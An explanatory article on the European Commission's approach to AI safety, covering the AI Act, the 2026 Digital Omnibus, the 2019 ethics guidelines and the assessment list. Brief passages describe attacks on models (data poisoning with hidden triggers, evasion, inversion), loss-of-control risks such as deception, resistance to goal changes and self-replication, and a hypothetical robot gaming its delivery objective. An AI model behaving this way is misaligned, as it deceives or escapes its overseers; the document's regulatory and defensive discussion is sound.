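# The European Commission's approach to AI safety and its requirements for trustworthy AI

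## Which documents make up the Commission's approach, and which of them bind anyone?

The European Commission is the executive arm of the European Union (EU). Since 2018 it has issued a strategy, a white paper, a draft law and guidance on what makes artificial intelligence (AI) safe and trustworthy, and it has asked others for ethics guidelines and technical standards. The main document is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a general law on AI that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. These documents differ in legal force. Companies can ignore the 2019 ethics guidelines without breaking the law, but they risk a fine if they sell a prohibited kind of AI system.

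Machines that act on their own were among the European Commission's early concerns. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Commission wrote that AI enables machines to "take and implement decisions without human intervention", and expected this ability to become standard in phones, cars, robots and online applications.

### Who does what

The Commission proposes EU laws, but only the elected European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, can pass them. Both can rewrite a proposal before they adopt it, and they have done so twice with AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists the chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, among the changes that Parliament and the Council made to the Commission's 2021 draft. In 2026 the two institutions added a ban on "nudifier" applications, which, as the law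 firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes, was not in the Commission's text. The Commission therefore now enforces some rules that it did not propose.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of independent experts the Commission appointed in 2018, wrote the ethics guidelines. It published a first draft in December 2018 and delivered a revised version in March 2019. The Commission's in-house scientists at the Joint Research Centre write technical reports that inform the rules but bind nobody. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical standards. The Commission asked them in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI.

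The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and certain AI systems, while authorities in the member states supervise most of the rest. Several bodies advise them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Risto Uuk, 2026) reports on November meetings of two of these bodies, the AI Board and the Advisory Forum. At the AI Board, member states compared their experience with market surveillance and prohibited practices. The Advisory Forum has two chairs, who represent commercial and non-commercial interests.

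The European Commission acknowledges in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, the Court may also cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the AI Office imposes on the operator of an AI system.

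### The documents in order

| Date | Document | Author | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | European AI strategy | Commission | None; policy |
| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | High-Level Expert Group | None; voluntary |
| 8 April 2019 | Communication COM(2019) 168, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* | Commission | None; political support for the guidelines |
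| February 2020 | White Paper on AI, with a report on safety and liability | Commission | None; options for a future law |
| April 2021 | Proposal for an AI regulation | Commission | None until adopted |
| 13 June 2024 | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Parliament and Council | Binding, in stages |
| July 2025 | Guidelines on the definition of an AI system and on prohibited practices | Commission | Not binding; show how the Commission reads the Act |
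| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office | Voluntary |
| 19 November 2025 | Proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI | Commission | None until adopted |
| 2026 | Draft guidelines on high-risk systems | Commission | None |
| 8 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Parliament and Council | Binding |

Only the two regulations in the table bind companies. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national law to implement it. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* reports that legislators disagreed about everything in the first of them, the AI Act, from its scope to its enforcement, and reached a compromise only in December 2023.

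The other documents still have some effect. The Commission's guidelines show companies how the enforcer interprets the law, and the Act requires member states to take them into account when implementing their penalty rules. A company that departs from the guidelines may still win in court, but it takes a risk. In January 2026, the European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) announced further guidance on classifying high-risk systems, on transparency and on reporting serious incidents. The transparency guidelines were out by late July, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

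The Code of Practice for general-purpose models carries less legal weight than an official standard. European Parliament Research observes that the Commission presents the code as a practical compliance tool comparable to an official standard, yet only an official standard gives a company a legal presumption that it complies. The European Parliament and Council say that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption. Providers can still rely on a code to show compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate.

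The Commission can also make binding rules by itself where a regulation delegates that power. It does so by adopting a "delegated act", which fills in or amends details and takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. By 2 August 2027, for example, the Commission must use such acts to specify where existing product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that overlapping duties can be reduced.

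### AI systems, autonomy and the people responsible

The Act's scope depends on its definition of an AI system, which runs on a machine, works with "varying levels of autonomy" and may continue to learn after release. The system "infers" from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". It does this for an objective that its developers may or may not have stated. The definition covers a warehouse robot as well as a software agent that operates entirely in virtual environments.

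Inference separates AI from ordinary software. A program that only executes rules written by people falls outside the definition, however long it runs unattended. The definition covers machine learning, including systems as simple as a spam filter trained on labelled emails. The Commission also counts expert systems as AI, which makes the boundary less clear, because human specialists encode the knowledge that these systems use to reason about new cases.

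In the Act, autonomy means only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the European Commission's guidelines exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that needs someone to type in the data still qualifies if it then produces the output by itself. A program that recommends a diagnosis and a driverless taxi are therefore both autonomous in the legal sense. Everyday usage is narrower and covers only systems that act on the physical or digital world with little or no human direction of each step. The Act has no separate category for such systems. The degree of autonomy matters later, when a developer has to decide what human oversight and safeguards the system needs.

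Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online edition of the Act's definitions, defines both. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a hospital buys a surgical robot, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A patient at home who asks a chatbot about the operation is neither, because that use is personal.

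A general-purpose AI model, as distinct from an AI system, "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. The usual example is the large language model inside a chatbot; the chatbot itself, with its interface and filters, is an AI system. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

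### The product-safety template

The AI Act follows the form of EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that system, the law sets only general essential requirements, such as that a machine must not injure its operator. At the Commission's request, standards bodies then work out the detail in harmonised standards. Manufacturers may prove safety in another way, but if they follow a standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal (the EU's legal gazette), authorities must presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Before sale, the product must go through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the law. Manufacturers carry this out themselves for many products, but for riskier ones they need a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do such checks. The manufacturer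 then affixes the CE mark and can sell across the EU, while market surveillance authorities watch for dangerous products already on sale. High-risk AI systems go through the same sequence. Without finished standards, their providers have duties worded in general terms and no officially recognised method for meeting them.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act's definitions and its first eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the prohibitions, which include social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Duties for providers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, began on 2 August 2026, the general date of application. Enforcement of the rules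 that already applied started the same day.

As of 6 December 2026, the Act's newest rules are those that took effect on 2 December. The Act now prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if that is the system's purpose or the provider has failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Generative systems already on the market before August also had to start marking their output as artificial in a machine-readable form by 2 December.

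The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and they contain most of the engineering demands, among them risk management, human oversight and robustness. The Omnibus sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

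Cars, aircraft and now machinery are covered by their own sector laws instead. Other systems already on the market come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The European Parliament and Council explain that a manufacturer that lawfully sells one surgical robot of a given type and model before August 2028 can go on selling identical ones afterwards with no additional obligations under the Act. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a design change.

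### Why the high-risk rules moved

Originally the rules for listed uses were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records that the Commission published a package of digital reforms on 19 November 2025 that included a delay. The new start would depend on whether standards and other support were ready, which the Commission itself would assess. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* sets out the objection that companies would have no firm date to plan for and that the Commission could move the deadline again. Parliament and Council replaced the mechanism with fixed dates, a change that A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists among the main compromises.

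Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation, dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The European Parliament and Council give practical reasons for the delay. Standards, national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late, which made compliance more burdensome than the legislators had expected. The Parliament and Council argue that keeping the 2026 date would have put the effective application of the rules at risk and raised costs without justification, and that the level of protection stays the same. Much of this is convincing. But they also blame late "common specifications" and "alternative guidance", which are largely the Commission's own job, so the Commission caused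 part of the delay.

Laura Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, accepts that enforcing the rules before the standards existed was widely seen as unworkable. She also places the reform in a wider campaign to cut regulation for the sake of competitiveness, in response to industry's demands. Parliament's negotiators wanted to take all the regulated product sectors out of the Act, arguing that they were already heavily regulated and that a second layer of rules would duplicate costs. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied other governments and the Commission for the same change. Caroli argues that this would have left those sectors in legal uncertainty until their own laws were rewritten, and would probably have led to inconsistent AI rules. In the end, only machinery, one of the twelve sectors, left the Act's framework. The critics who see more than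 a technical adjustment have a point, because missing standards justify a delay but do not explain an attempt to exempt whole industries.

Other critics focus on the gap itself. Tech Policy Press, which also published Caroli's analysis, ran an April 2026 article headlined "EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight". The rule on older systems gives some support to that concern, because a later deadline gives providers more time to bring designs to market that they can then keep selling unchanged. Caroli, however, calls the outcome "reasonably balanced" and notes that the core requirements did not change in substance.

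Because the dates are fixed, the high-risk rules will start whether or not the standards are finished. The legislators have told the Commission to have its supporting measures ready in time. It must publish guidelines on combining the Act with existing product laws by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

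## Which risks do the Commission's documents target?

The risks in the Commission's documents range from a robot injuring a bystander to a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Injuries fit most easily into existing law, because the EU had regulated dangerous products for decades before manufacturers put AI in them. In February 2020, the Commission published a report, COM(2020) 64, on whether that law was adequate for products containing AI.

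### Why AI strains product-safety law

Product-safety law works best when a product does not change after it leaves the factory. The manufacturer can then examine it, foresee how people will use and misuse it, and deal with the dangers before sale. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists features of AI, robots and connected devices that complicate this process. The Commission still saw value in the existing law, whose technology-neutral rules also cover robots and make the producer responsible for the whole product, including the software. But legislators had written much of it before these technologies existed, and it had gaps.

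Autonomy is the hardest feature for safety law to accommodate. If a product changes its behaviour as it learns, the manufacturer's risk assessment may no longer describe it. The product may also cause mental harm, which safety law seldom considered. The Commission's example is a humanoid robot that works with older people and could cause them long periods of stress without ever striking anyone. Older people feel safer when they have secure relationships with care staff and control over their daily routines, and a robot that sets those routines itself could take that control away. The Commission suggested an explicit duty to consider mental harm, human oversight from the design stage onwards, and a new risk assessment when a product's function changes in an important way. Railway law already had a similar procedure for vehicles modified after certification.

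In 2020 this concern was partly about the future. In a footnote reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2020)64* (2020), the Commission explains that "self-learning" had so far mostly meant learning during training, and that AI machines did not have to keep learning after deployment.

Opacity matters most after an accident. The Commission mentions package delivery robots among the machines that could expose the public to significant harm. If one knocked down a pedestrian, investigators would have to find out whether a sensor, the software, the training data or the operator was at fault, but they may not be able to follow how a model that learned its behaviour from examples reached its decision. One remedy under consideration was to make developers disclose the design parameters and information about the datasets when accidents occur.

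The Commission used a fruit-picking robot to illustrate the risk of dependence on data. Such robots' algorithms already classified fruit correctly more than 90% of the time, but a gap in the training data could cause a robot to make a bad decision that injures an animal or a person. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the remaining errors may include a dangerous one, such as failing to recognise a hand among the leaves.

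Connectivity can make an otherwise harmless product dangerous. Iceland used the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products to report a smart watch that parents buy to keep their children safe. The watch could not hurt a child directly, but its security was so weak that a stranger could use it to track or contact the child. Germany reported a car radio with possible security gaps that might give an outsider access to the vehicle's connected control systems. Outside a few sectors, such as medical devices, product law did not require protection against cyberattacks that endanger users.

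Software also lets manufacturers change a product after they have sold it. During a recall in 2017, a smartphone maker sent out an update that cut the battery capacity of the recalled phones to zero, so that people would stop using them. Updates can also introduce new dangers. The European Commission compared safety updates to maintenance, unless they substantially modify the product. The law might then treat the modified product as a new one, and the manufacturer would have to show again that it complies. Few rules dealt with stand-alone software, such as an app that the owner downloads later.

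The watch, the radio and the phone were real cases, but the dangers of the fruit picker and the care robot were hypothetical. The Commission gave no figures on how often AI had injured anyone, so its report is better evidence of gaps in the law than of the size of the problem. Its analysis has still lasted. In the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council name the specific risks behind the high-risk rules as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The 2020 report had covered all of these at length except bias.

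### The expert group's concerns

AI can also do harm when it works as its owner wants. A camera that recognises every face in a crowd has no defect, and product-safety law barely covers it. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had considered such uses before the 2020 report. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) contains a list of "critical concerns". The final text of April 2019 keeps the list under the same five headings, slightly reworded.

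The experts were concerned about AI that identifies people without their consent, through face recognition, voice detection or supposed lie detection. They accepted it for purposes such as detecting fraud or terrorist financing, but where no law clearly justified it, they wanted developers to assume that people had not consented. They also objected to covert AI, meaning systems that people mistake for human beings. They noted borderline cases, such as a human voice that passes through an AI filter, and called for careful ethical assessment of robots that look like people. They were also concerned about public authorities scoring citizens' "moral personality" or "ethical integrity" across all areas of life. Schools and driving-licence authorities already score people for narrow purposes, and for this kind of scoring the experts asked for a transparent procedure and, ideally, a way to opt out.

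The experts used their strongest language about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. They feared an uncontrollable arms race. They conceded that such weapons might reduce collateral damage, but backed the European Parliament's call for a binding common position on human control.

The last heading was "potential longer-term concerns", and in the draft it had three examples:

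- artificial consciousness, which could create suffering in machines and might oblige people to give them rights;
- artificial moral agents, which would reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them, and so make it harder to hold humans responsible;
- artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision, and might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully.

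The experts called these scenarios speculative and their probability perhaps very low, but argued that the possible harm was high enough to justify spending resources on reducing the uncertainty. The group described this passage as "highly controversial" among its members and asked the public for comments on the draft. It received more than 500, according to TALP (2019), a language-technology research centre in Barcelona.

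The final guidelines cut the passage to a short paragraph and removed the explanations of the three scenarios. A footnote listed the scenarios along with superintelligence and added that many people thought them unrealistic. The guidelines also replaced the call to invest resources with a call for regular assessments. The disagreement remained, but the text no longer described how a self-improving system might depart from its designers' intentions. That idea returned six years later in the rules for general-purpose models.

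### What counts as a risk in the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, the last of which include democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The harm may be physical, psychological, societal or economic, so both a broken arm and a rejected job application can count. The Act also aims to let AI products move freely between member states under one set of rules.

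Digital Policy Alert, an online database of digital regulation, reproduces a technical definition of risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. A warehouse robot that often scrapes the shelves may pose less risk than a surgical robot that fails once in ten thousand operations, because the surgical robot's failure can kill.

The definition comes from product safety, where engineers can estimate the probability and severity of harm, for instance as injuries per million hours of use. It is harder to apply elsewhere. The Act gives no formula for combining the two and no scale for comparing an injury with an invasion of privacy. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had observed that science cannot compute the likelihood of unprecedented events, which it called "black swans", so anyone who applies the definition to them has to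 rely on judgement.

### Four tiers and ten prohibitions

The Act sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describe prohibitions, requirements for high-risk systems and transparency duties. AI systems covered by none of these form a fourth tier.

| Tier | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nobody may sell the system for the practice or use it that way | Social scoring |
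| High risk | The provider must meet detailed requirements before sale | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Transparency | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or its output | A customer-service chatbot |
| All other systems | No specific requirements for the system | A spam filter |

The tiers can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants must meet both the high-risk requirements and the transparency duty. Even in the lowest tier, every provider and deployer must support its staff in learning about AI, and general consumer and data-protection law still applies. Whether a system legally counts as high-risk depends on its use or its role in a regulated product.

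*Chapter II*, an independent online edition of the prohibitions, counts ten since the 2026 amendment, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. In brief, they cover:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm;
- exploitation of people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in the same way;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life;
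- predictions that a person will commit a crime, if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits;
- face-recognition databases that grow by indiscriminate collection of images from the internet or security cameras;
- inference of emotions at work or in education;
- use of biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- live remote identification of people in public places by the police;
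- realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent;
- child sexual abuse material.

Several of these bans have exceptions. *Article 5* (2024) allows emotion inference for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and certain victims of crime, to avert a threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The European Parliament and Council justify the general ban on live identification on the grounds that it can make people feel constantly watched, which may deter them from joining a demonstration, and that its errors can fall more heavily on some ethnic groups, ages or sexes. The ban on manipulation does not cover ordinary lawful advertising.

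The last two prohibitions in the list were added in 2026. The ban on sexual images covers only realistic depictions, so cartoons fall outside it. The European Parliament and Council list suitable safeguards against both kinds of material, such as cleaner training data, training the model to refuse, and output filters. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system in order to make such material.

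The Act thus addresses the expert group's concerns about identification and scoring with prohibitions, at least in part, and its concern about covert AI with a transparency duty. It has no rule on autonomous weapons, which also concerned the group, because it excludes AI for military, defence and national security purposes, even when a private company supplies or operates it. The European Parliament and Council argue that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is the better framework for lethal force. The exclusion depends on how a system is used. An army can buy a civilian drone for combat without the Act applying to that use, but if it lends a surveillance drone to the police, the Act covers the police work and the police must make sure that the drone complies. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes also has to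 comply.

### From extinction risk to four systemic risks

In her State of the Union speech of 13 September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted a warning that leading AI developers and researchers had signed in May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories placed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Von der Leyen called for an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, similar to the one on climate change.

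The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which Parliament and the Council added, is worded less dramatically than the speech. It covers "systemic risk", which arises from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products that companies build on them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the Commission's examples, which include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

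The Code of Practice of July 2025 makes this general idea specific by naming four risks that providers who follow the Code must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is the risk that a model could enable attacks or accidents with such materials. A model does so if it makes it significantly easier for malicious people to design, obtain or use weapons, or significantly increases the damage they can do. Cyber offence, which is defined similarly, concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, and covers models that find software vulnerabilities automatically, write code to exploit them or help attackers work at greater scale.

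Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The Code singles out long conversations in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence. It requires a provider to examine what its model could do before anyone has used it for manipulation. The Act's ban on manipulation instead applies to systems that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm.

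Loss of control, the risk most closely related to autonomous systems, arises when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include misalignment with human intentions, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, self-replication, self-improvement and the pursuit of power. The Code repeats much of the expert group's 2018 scenario of a self-improving machine, but leaves out consciousness and moral agency. It also sets a lower threshold than that scenario, since a model without general intelligence can pose this risk if its operators cannot dependably stop it.

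### Do tiers based on use miss dangerous capabilities?

A provider decides what its system is for, but the system may have other capabilities that can cause harm. A writing assistant belongs in a low-risk tier even if its underlying model could also explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Critics objected that the Commission's 2021 draft, which was built around intended uses, would overlook such a model, and they were largely right.

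Much of this objection does not apply to the Act as it stands. The duties on systemic risk depend on a model's capabilities, whatever its provider sells it for. Even the original prohibitions do not depend wholly on purpose. The ban on manipulation covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, and the European Parliament and Council state that the provider need not intend the harm. The 2026 amendment goes further. Whatever a system's stated purpose, a provider without reasonable safeguards breaks the new rules if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the forbidden material a foreseeable and reproducible result.

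The amendment applies this capability test only to sexual images and abuse material, and the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) concerns the providers of the most capable models, not AI systems. A developer could connect a less capable model to a bank account, a web browser and automated tools, and the result might be more dangerous than the model alone. Neither the tiers nor the Code would require a safety assessment of that combination unless its use fell under a prohibition or in the high-risk tier.

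### Do speculative risks crowd out present harms?

Another objection is that attention to catastrophes comes at the expense of people AI already harms, such as job applicants rejected by a biased program. Discrimination is not among the Code's four specified risks. Defenders reply that the Code covers more than these four. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, shows that providers must also look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, with examples such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

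That reply is only partly convincing. Providers must always assess the four specified risks, but they must identify any others themselves, which gives them more room to decide that a problem is not systemic. Catastrophic risks therefore come first in the Code. The reason is the one the expert group gave in 2018, that a small probability of enormous harm can outweigh a larger probability of limited harm. Whether it does here depends on probabilities that nobody can calculate with confidence.

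The objection is weaker against the Act as a whole. Its prohibitions deal almost entirely with existing practices, and legislators added the two newest because "nudification" applications had already spread. Most of the high-risk tier also covers familiar decisions about jobs, schooling or policing. The critics have a better argument about the timetable, because the Commission can already enforce the rules on systemic risk, while the requirements for hiring software are still a year away. Job applicants have to wait for that protection, though late standards caused the delay rather than fear of extinction.

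## What did the 2019 guidelines say makes AI trustworthy?

The High-Level Expert Group's 2019 ethics guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with the laws that apply to it. Ethical AI respects principles that the law may not cover. Robust AI does not cause harm by accident, whether through a technical fault or because its makers misjudged the setting in which people would use it. A system needs all three qualities, so a companion app that worked flawlessly and broke no law would still fail the definition if it made lonely users dependent on it.

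The guidelines give advice only on ethics and robustness. Companies have to find out for themselves which laws apply, as the European Commission notes in *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The December 2018 draft had combined fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles in a single component, and some commenters suspected an attempt to replace law with ethics. Nathalie Smuha (2019) writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that a small "legal task force" then went through the text to separate law from ethics. Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group at the Commission.

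Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in an April 2019 article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy government with reliable AI can do wrong more effectively. Readers of the draft had raised a similar point, so the group added a paragraph that applies the word to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself. The addition deals with the logical objection but makes trustworthiness harder to test, because an engineer can examine a robot but not its buyer's intentions.

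### From rights to requirements

The group had 52 members, among them company managers, academics, trade unionists and consumer advocates, and its rules called for consensus. Fundamental rights gave them common ground, according to Smuha. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already set these rights down, and international human rights law contains similar ones. From them the group drew four principles:

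- **Respect for human autonomy:** AI should support people's own decisions and not manipulate them.
- **Prevention of harm:** AI should not injure people in body or mind.
- **Fairness:** AI should treat people equally, and anyone it wrongs should be able to seek a remedy.
- **Explicability:** People should be able to find out what a system does and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision.

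The group then turned the principles into seven requirements, and the requirements into a list of questions for developers. For example, the Charter protects everyone's physical and mental integrity. That right supports the principle of preventing harm, which leads to the requirement of technical robustness and safety. One of the questions under this requirement is whether the developer has tested a fallback plan.

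Each step requires a judgement that does not follow from the previous one. For example, a right to physical integrity does not determine how often a robot may fail, and the guidelines set no figure.

| Requirement | Main principle behind it | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | Help people make informed choices, and let a person oversee the system. The less a person can oversee it, the more testing it needs. |
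| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Build a system that withstands attacks and errors, and keep unintended harm small and, where possible, reversible. |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Protect personal data throughout the system's life. Deal with errors and bias in a dataset before training on it. |
| Transparency | Explicability | Keep records of decisions, explain them as far as possible, state the system's limits and tell people that they are dealing with AI. |
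| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Look for bias from the start, design for people of all ages and abilities, and consult those whom the system affects. |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | Consider the effects on the environment, other sentient beings, democracy and future generations. |
| Accountability | Fairness | Let auditors examine the system, report and reduce its harmful effects, and give people a way to obtain redress. |

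The European Commission endorsed all seven requirements and wanted developers to apply them in proportion to the possible harm. Software that suggests an unsuitable book, for example, needs less oversight than software that could misdiagnose cancer. Oversight can range from intervention in every decision to overall control over when and how to use the system.

### Technical robustness and safety

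An attacker can target an AI system's model as well as the computer that runs it. In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the final version of its questions, the High-Level Expert Group on AI names three kinds of attack on the model. In data poisoning, an attacker slips bad examples into the training data, sometimes to plant a hidden trigger for later use. In model evasion, the attacker designs an input that looks normal to a person but is misclassified by the model, for instance by changing a few pixels in a picture. In model inversion, the attacker uses access to a model to infer information about its training data, which may be private.

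A fallback plan sets out what the system does when something goes wrong. Stopping is not always safe. A delivery robot that halts in a hospital corridor may block a patient on the way to surgery. The group therefore asks whether developers have tested their fallback plans and have procedures to trigger them, whatever the cause of the error. It also suggests a duplicate or parallel system, which can be conventional software, to keep the machine working if a component fails. Developers also need a procedure for low confidence scores, which indicate that the system's output may be wrong. In that case, the robot might slow down or call a member of staff.

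Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct, and it can mislead. Suppose that one in every 100 camera images shows a person in the robot's path. A detector that never reports anyone is then 99% accurate and completely useless. The group warns that accuracy may be the wrong measure and suggests counting false alarms and missed cases, or using the F1 score, which combines them:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

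Here TP is the number of people the detector correctly reports, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of people it misses. Over those 100 images, the useless detector reports no one correctly, raises no false alarms and misses one person, so its F1 score is zero. Whichever measure a developer uses, the system must at least correctly indicate how accurate it is, and users need to know its level of accuracy.

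A reliable system behaves as expected even with inputs that were not used in its training or testing. A reproducible system gives closely matching results when someone repeats a test with the same input and method. A robot that drives into the same glass door on every run is reproducible but not reliable. Its reproducibility still helps investigators, who can recreate the accident and look for its cause.

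### When the requirements conflict

Commenters on the draft asked what a developer should do if two principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Developers should identify the interests at stake, acknowledge the conflict openly, and weigh each option's risks to safety and to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. They must then justify and document their choice.

Accuracy and explainability often conflict in this way. For example, a hospital might have to choose between two programs for finding tumours in scans. The first misses 3 tumours in every 100 but doesn't show how it reached its results. The second misses 6 but shows which features led to each result. The principle of preventing harm favours the first program because it finds three more tumours in every 100, while explicability favours the second because a doctor who can see the basis for a result is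 more likely to notice when it is wrong.

The guidelines accept that developers cannot always explain a model's output. When they can't, the guidelines call for other safeguards, such as records that auditors can trace and plain information about what the system can and cannot do. A hospital could reasonably choose an opaque program to read scans, have a radiologist read every scan as well, and record how often the two disagree. An explainable program might be the better choice for deciding on welfare benefits, because people who do not know why they were refused will struggle to appeal.

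According to the guidelines, some conflicts have no acceptable compromise, and certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute. Smuha quotes their conclusion that in such a case the system "should not proceed in that form". Otherwise, the guidelines do not rank the principles, so two hospitals could weigh the same figures, reach opposite decisions and both follow the guidelines, as long as each can show its reasoning.

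### The assessment list and its pilot

The list is a voluntary questionnaire that developers and users of AI fill in themselves. It also covers systems that act without a person directing each step. The makers of the hospital delivery robot would have to consider these questions, among others:

- Can someone safely stop the robot in the middle of a task?
- Which extra controls does its autonomy call for?
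- If it keeps learning, could it discover unusual ways to score well on its objective?
- Could its own operation make its training data or assumptions invalid?
- Can the team trace which data and which model led to a particular decision?
- How will the team recognise a change big enough to need a new safety review?

The question about unusual ways to score well concerns a known weakness of machine learning. A robot that earns points for fast deliveries might learn to leave medicines at the nearest ward instead of the right one. Its training data could become invalid if nurses changed their routes to avoid it, because the robot would be predicting movements that people no longer make.

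The group had wanted to try the list on a few real uses before publishing it, but the Commission had given it nine months to write the whole document. Its members remained sceptical about releasing an untested list and proposed a pilot, which ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Participants could fill in an online survey or share good practice on a Commission forum, and the group held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. The Commission puts the total at more than 350 "stakeholders", a term that covers individuals as well as organisations, since it had invited both. Participants volunteered, so the feedback probably came mostly from people who already took the subject seriously.

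The group published the revised list on 17 July 2020, along with an interactive web version that has explanatory notes for many of the questions. Organisations can now pick the questions that suit their sector and add their own, a response to the finding that a single list did not fit every use. Some technical questions also became more exact. For example, the revised list covers poisoning, evasion and inversion, where the 2019 list covered data pollution and cyber-attacks in general terms.

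The new list is still easier to use for starting a discussion than for deciding whether a system is safe. It includes a question about whether the developer has defined risk levels, but does not specify which levels are acceptable. It recommends a team that includes data scientists, lawyers, front-line staff and managers, which a small firm may not have. It also describes model inversion inconsistently. In the question, the attack reveals the model's parameters, but in the glossary it reveals the training data, so a developer could test for one and overlook the other.

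The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system meets the seven requirements just because someone has completed the list. Researchers have since tried the list on driver-assistance software, where engineers already have detailed safety standards to compare it with.

### Were the guidelines "ethics washing"?

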